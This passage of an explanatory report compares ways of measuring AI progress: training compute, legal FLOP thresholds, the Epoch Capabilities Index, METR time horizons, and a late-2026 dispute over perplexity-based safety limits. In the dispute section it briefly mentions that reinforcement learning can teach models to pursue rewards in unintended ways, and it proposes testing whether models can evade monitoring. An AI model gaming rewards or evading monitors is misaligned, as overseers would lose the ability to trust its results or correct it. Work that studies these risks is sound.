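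## Other measures of progress

Anyone who distrusts parameter counts can use a fuller measure of what went into a model, such as training compute, or test what the model can do.

### Training compute

Forecasters moved from parameter counts to training compute mainly because compute reflects the amount of training data as well as model size. It also avoids the problem of how to count embeddings and inactive experts. Rahman and colleagues note that the models trained with the most compute also tend to perform best on benchmarks.

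Compute doesn't measure how well a developer used it. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then post-train it to be a useful assistant, now largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the techniques behind reasoning models, the same post-training budget could have matched that performance after only $20 million of pretraining. OpenAI therefore probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so a ranking by compute would put the older, weaker model first.

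A bigger discrepancy emerged in December 2026, when Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* adds that many took far less. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from July 2025, is at least five times higher. Outsiders had long overestimated how much compute the largest models took to train, which is a reason to be wary of compute estimates for any company that discloses nothing.

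### Thresholds in law

The EU has used both parameter counts and training compute to identify general-purpose AI models. Recital 98 of its AI Act says that a model is indicated to be general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a different indicative test, which is that the model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this threshold because training a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

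The Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP is a poor match for the recital's one billion parameters, and in practice it is much harder to meet. By the 6ND rule, a billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens. Google trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 2 trillion, so it meets the recital's test but used only about an eighth of the compute the Commission's threshold requires. Even the 4-billion version falls just short, at 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the threshold corresponds to a model with about 29 billion parameters.

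The condition about language and images makes sense because compute measures how much calculation went into a model, not how many different things it can do. By Rahman and colleagues' count, the first two models above 10²³ FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which could only play Go.

Other thresholds are meant to cover the most powerful models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models would fall below California's threshold. Caputo (2025) had already warned, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that lawmakers were assuming more pretraining was the way to more capable models just as companies were turning to reasoning.

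Fixed thresholds can also become too broad. Rahman and colleagues calculated in 2024 that if compute kept growing fourfold a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be over 1,000 times smaller than the leading models by 2026, and suggested that thresholds might have to rise. But if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, thresholds should fall. The case for keeping compute in law is mostly practical, because developers can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

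### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models approach the top score on a single benchmark too quickly for it to show a long trend. Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93 per cent without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the score.

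The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

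Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has a difficulty of 145, and a is 0.1 for both. A model that scores 90 per cent on the easy benchmark has a capability of 142. Another model that scores 50 per cent on the hard one has a capability of 145, so it ranks higher despite its lower score, even though the two models were never run on the same benchmark. This comparison works only if enough other models have been run on both benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method still works when many results are missing, so nobody has to run every model on every benchmark.

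Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 in autumn 2026. These gaps are small, given that Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals are about three points wide for o1 and o3 and nearly five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order also depends on the subject. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164.

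The index seems to track the broad trend well. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Starting from o1-mini's 137, that rate gives about 165 two years later, very close to Astra's score. Parameter counts would show no unusual change in September 2024.

The formula ranks models, but the distances between them depend on its assumed shape, so "14 points a year" doesn't mean that ability grows by equal amounts. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the company's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. It also reports METR's caution that such an index could exaggerate the real improvement, because the benchmarks are mostly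 tasks with answers that are easy to check.

Epoch AI's experience supports the caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the organisation's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

For historians, the main drawback is that the index can only score models that have been run on its tests, which excludes early systems such as SNARC. When Epoch AI studied whether progress had sped up, it extended the index back to GPT-3.5, from March 2022.

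### Time horizons

METR's time horizon gives ability a unit that anyone can understand, the length of a task. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the time the task takes a human, b is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The formula has the same shape as the ECI's. The difference is that METR takes the difficulty of a task from human working time, while the ECI infers it from the models' own scores.

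METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is always much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that both come from the same curve. With a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and a steepness of 0.6 (chosen for illustration), a model would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 2.4 hours. A model may finish a 12-hour task in minutes, so the horizon is not how long the model works.

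Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.7 to 10.4. Understanding AI gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66. That interval is so wide because the model failed very few of the tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

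METR responded in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers work that requires judgement. The horizon had been doubling about every four months, a rate that would take it from 12 hours in February to nearly 60 by November. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did much worse on some of the new tasks. The models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, and were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

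The human times are another weak point, because METR treated them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in those times included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but it could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would be too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

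Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the charts imply, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasters had projected. Four months at one company is a short record of growth, but the objection that the charted horizons are too long for real work is convincing. Real work is messier than tasks that a program can mark, and METR's results on judgement suggest the same. The horizon is therefore better for comparing models than for deciding how long a task to give one.

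### Perplexity and the dispute of late 2026

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Companies usually report the loss itself. Measuring it requires only the model and some text that wasn't in its training data, not exam questions or human testers.

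In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's internal code, the log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models better.

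At the end of the month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of the measure. Laboratories test on different texts, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that minimum, a small improvement could correspond to a large gain in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts text well also has to predict the mistakes people write.

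Scores also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. If two models predict equally well, with a loss of 0.2 per byte of text, the one whose tokens average four bytes has a loss of 0.8 per token, and the one whose tokens average five bytes has a loss of 1.0. Microsoft could make a fair comparison because it used OpenAI's test text and the same tokens. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested laboratories may have to report the loss per byte instead. This would correct for different tokens but not for different test texts.

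On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Faisal and IT之家 report the figures he used, which compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

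| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have practically the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss and only the third-highest score, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same thing, with nearly equal losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. (Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index relies mostly on private benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, although o1 and o3 come out within two points on both.)

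Kaplan also argued that a target based on loss would be easy to game. A company could stay under the limit by pretraining a smaller model and relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to pursue rewards in unintended ways. He would rather combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and independent auditors working inside the laboratories.

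The table rules out using loss alone, but Pachocki hadn't proposed that, and he had already conceded that reasoning raises ability without lowering perplexity. thezvi makes the same point using OpenAI's chart, where the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The remaining argument for loss is that a developer can measure it before post-training brings out a model's abilities, whereas an index shows them only afterwards. Kaplan accepts that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, which makes it useful as an early warning but unreliable as an upper limit.

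### Six models, three rankings

Ranking the same models by different measures shows how much the order depends on the measure. The six language models below all have published parameter counts and enough published detail to calculate their compute. MMLU is used in place of a capability index because it has scores for all six. The scores for PaLM, Llama 2 and Gemma 3 come from their developers.

| Model | Released | Parameters (rank) | Training compute in FLOP (rank) | MMLU (rank) |
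|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion (3) | 3.2 × 10²³ (6) | 43.9% (6) |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion (2) | 5.0 × 10²³ (5) | 60.0% (5) |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion (4=) | 5.9 × 10²³ (4) | 67.6% (4) |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion (1) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ (1) | 69.3% (2) |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion (4=) | 8.1 × 10²³ (3) | 68.9% (3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 27 billion (6) | 2.3 × 10²⁴ (2) | 78.6% (1) |

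The six models make 15 pairs. Ranking the models by compute gives the same order as MMLU for 14 of them. The exception is PaLM and Gemma 3, whose compute differs by about a tenth. Ranking by parameter count matches the MMLU order for 5 pairs, fewer than random guessing would on average, and reverses it for 9, with one tie.

If a milestone were any model that set a record among these models, the milestones by parameter count would be GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, and progress would have stopped with PaLM in April 2022. Using compute instead would add Chinchilla, but only narrowly, because Hoffmann and colleagues' own figure for Gopher is almost the same. Using MMLU scores would add both Chinchilla and Gemma 3.

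Compute works well as a measure here partly because all six are ordinary language models from before reasoning training or, in Gemma 3's case, tested without it. The result is very different for Kaplan's four models, which are, in order of release, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3. After GPT-4o, a list of records by loss would add only GPT-4.5, while a list by capability score would add only o1 and o3.
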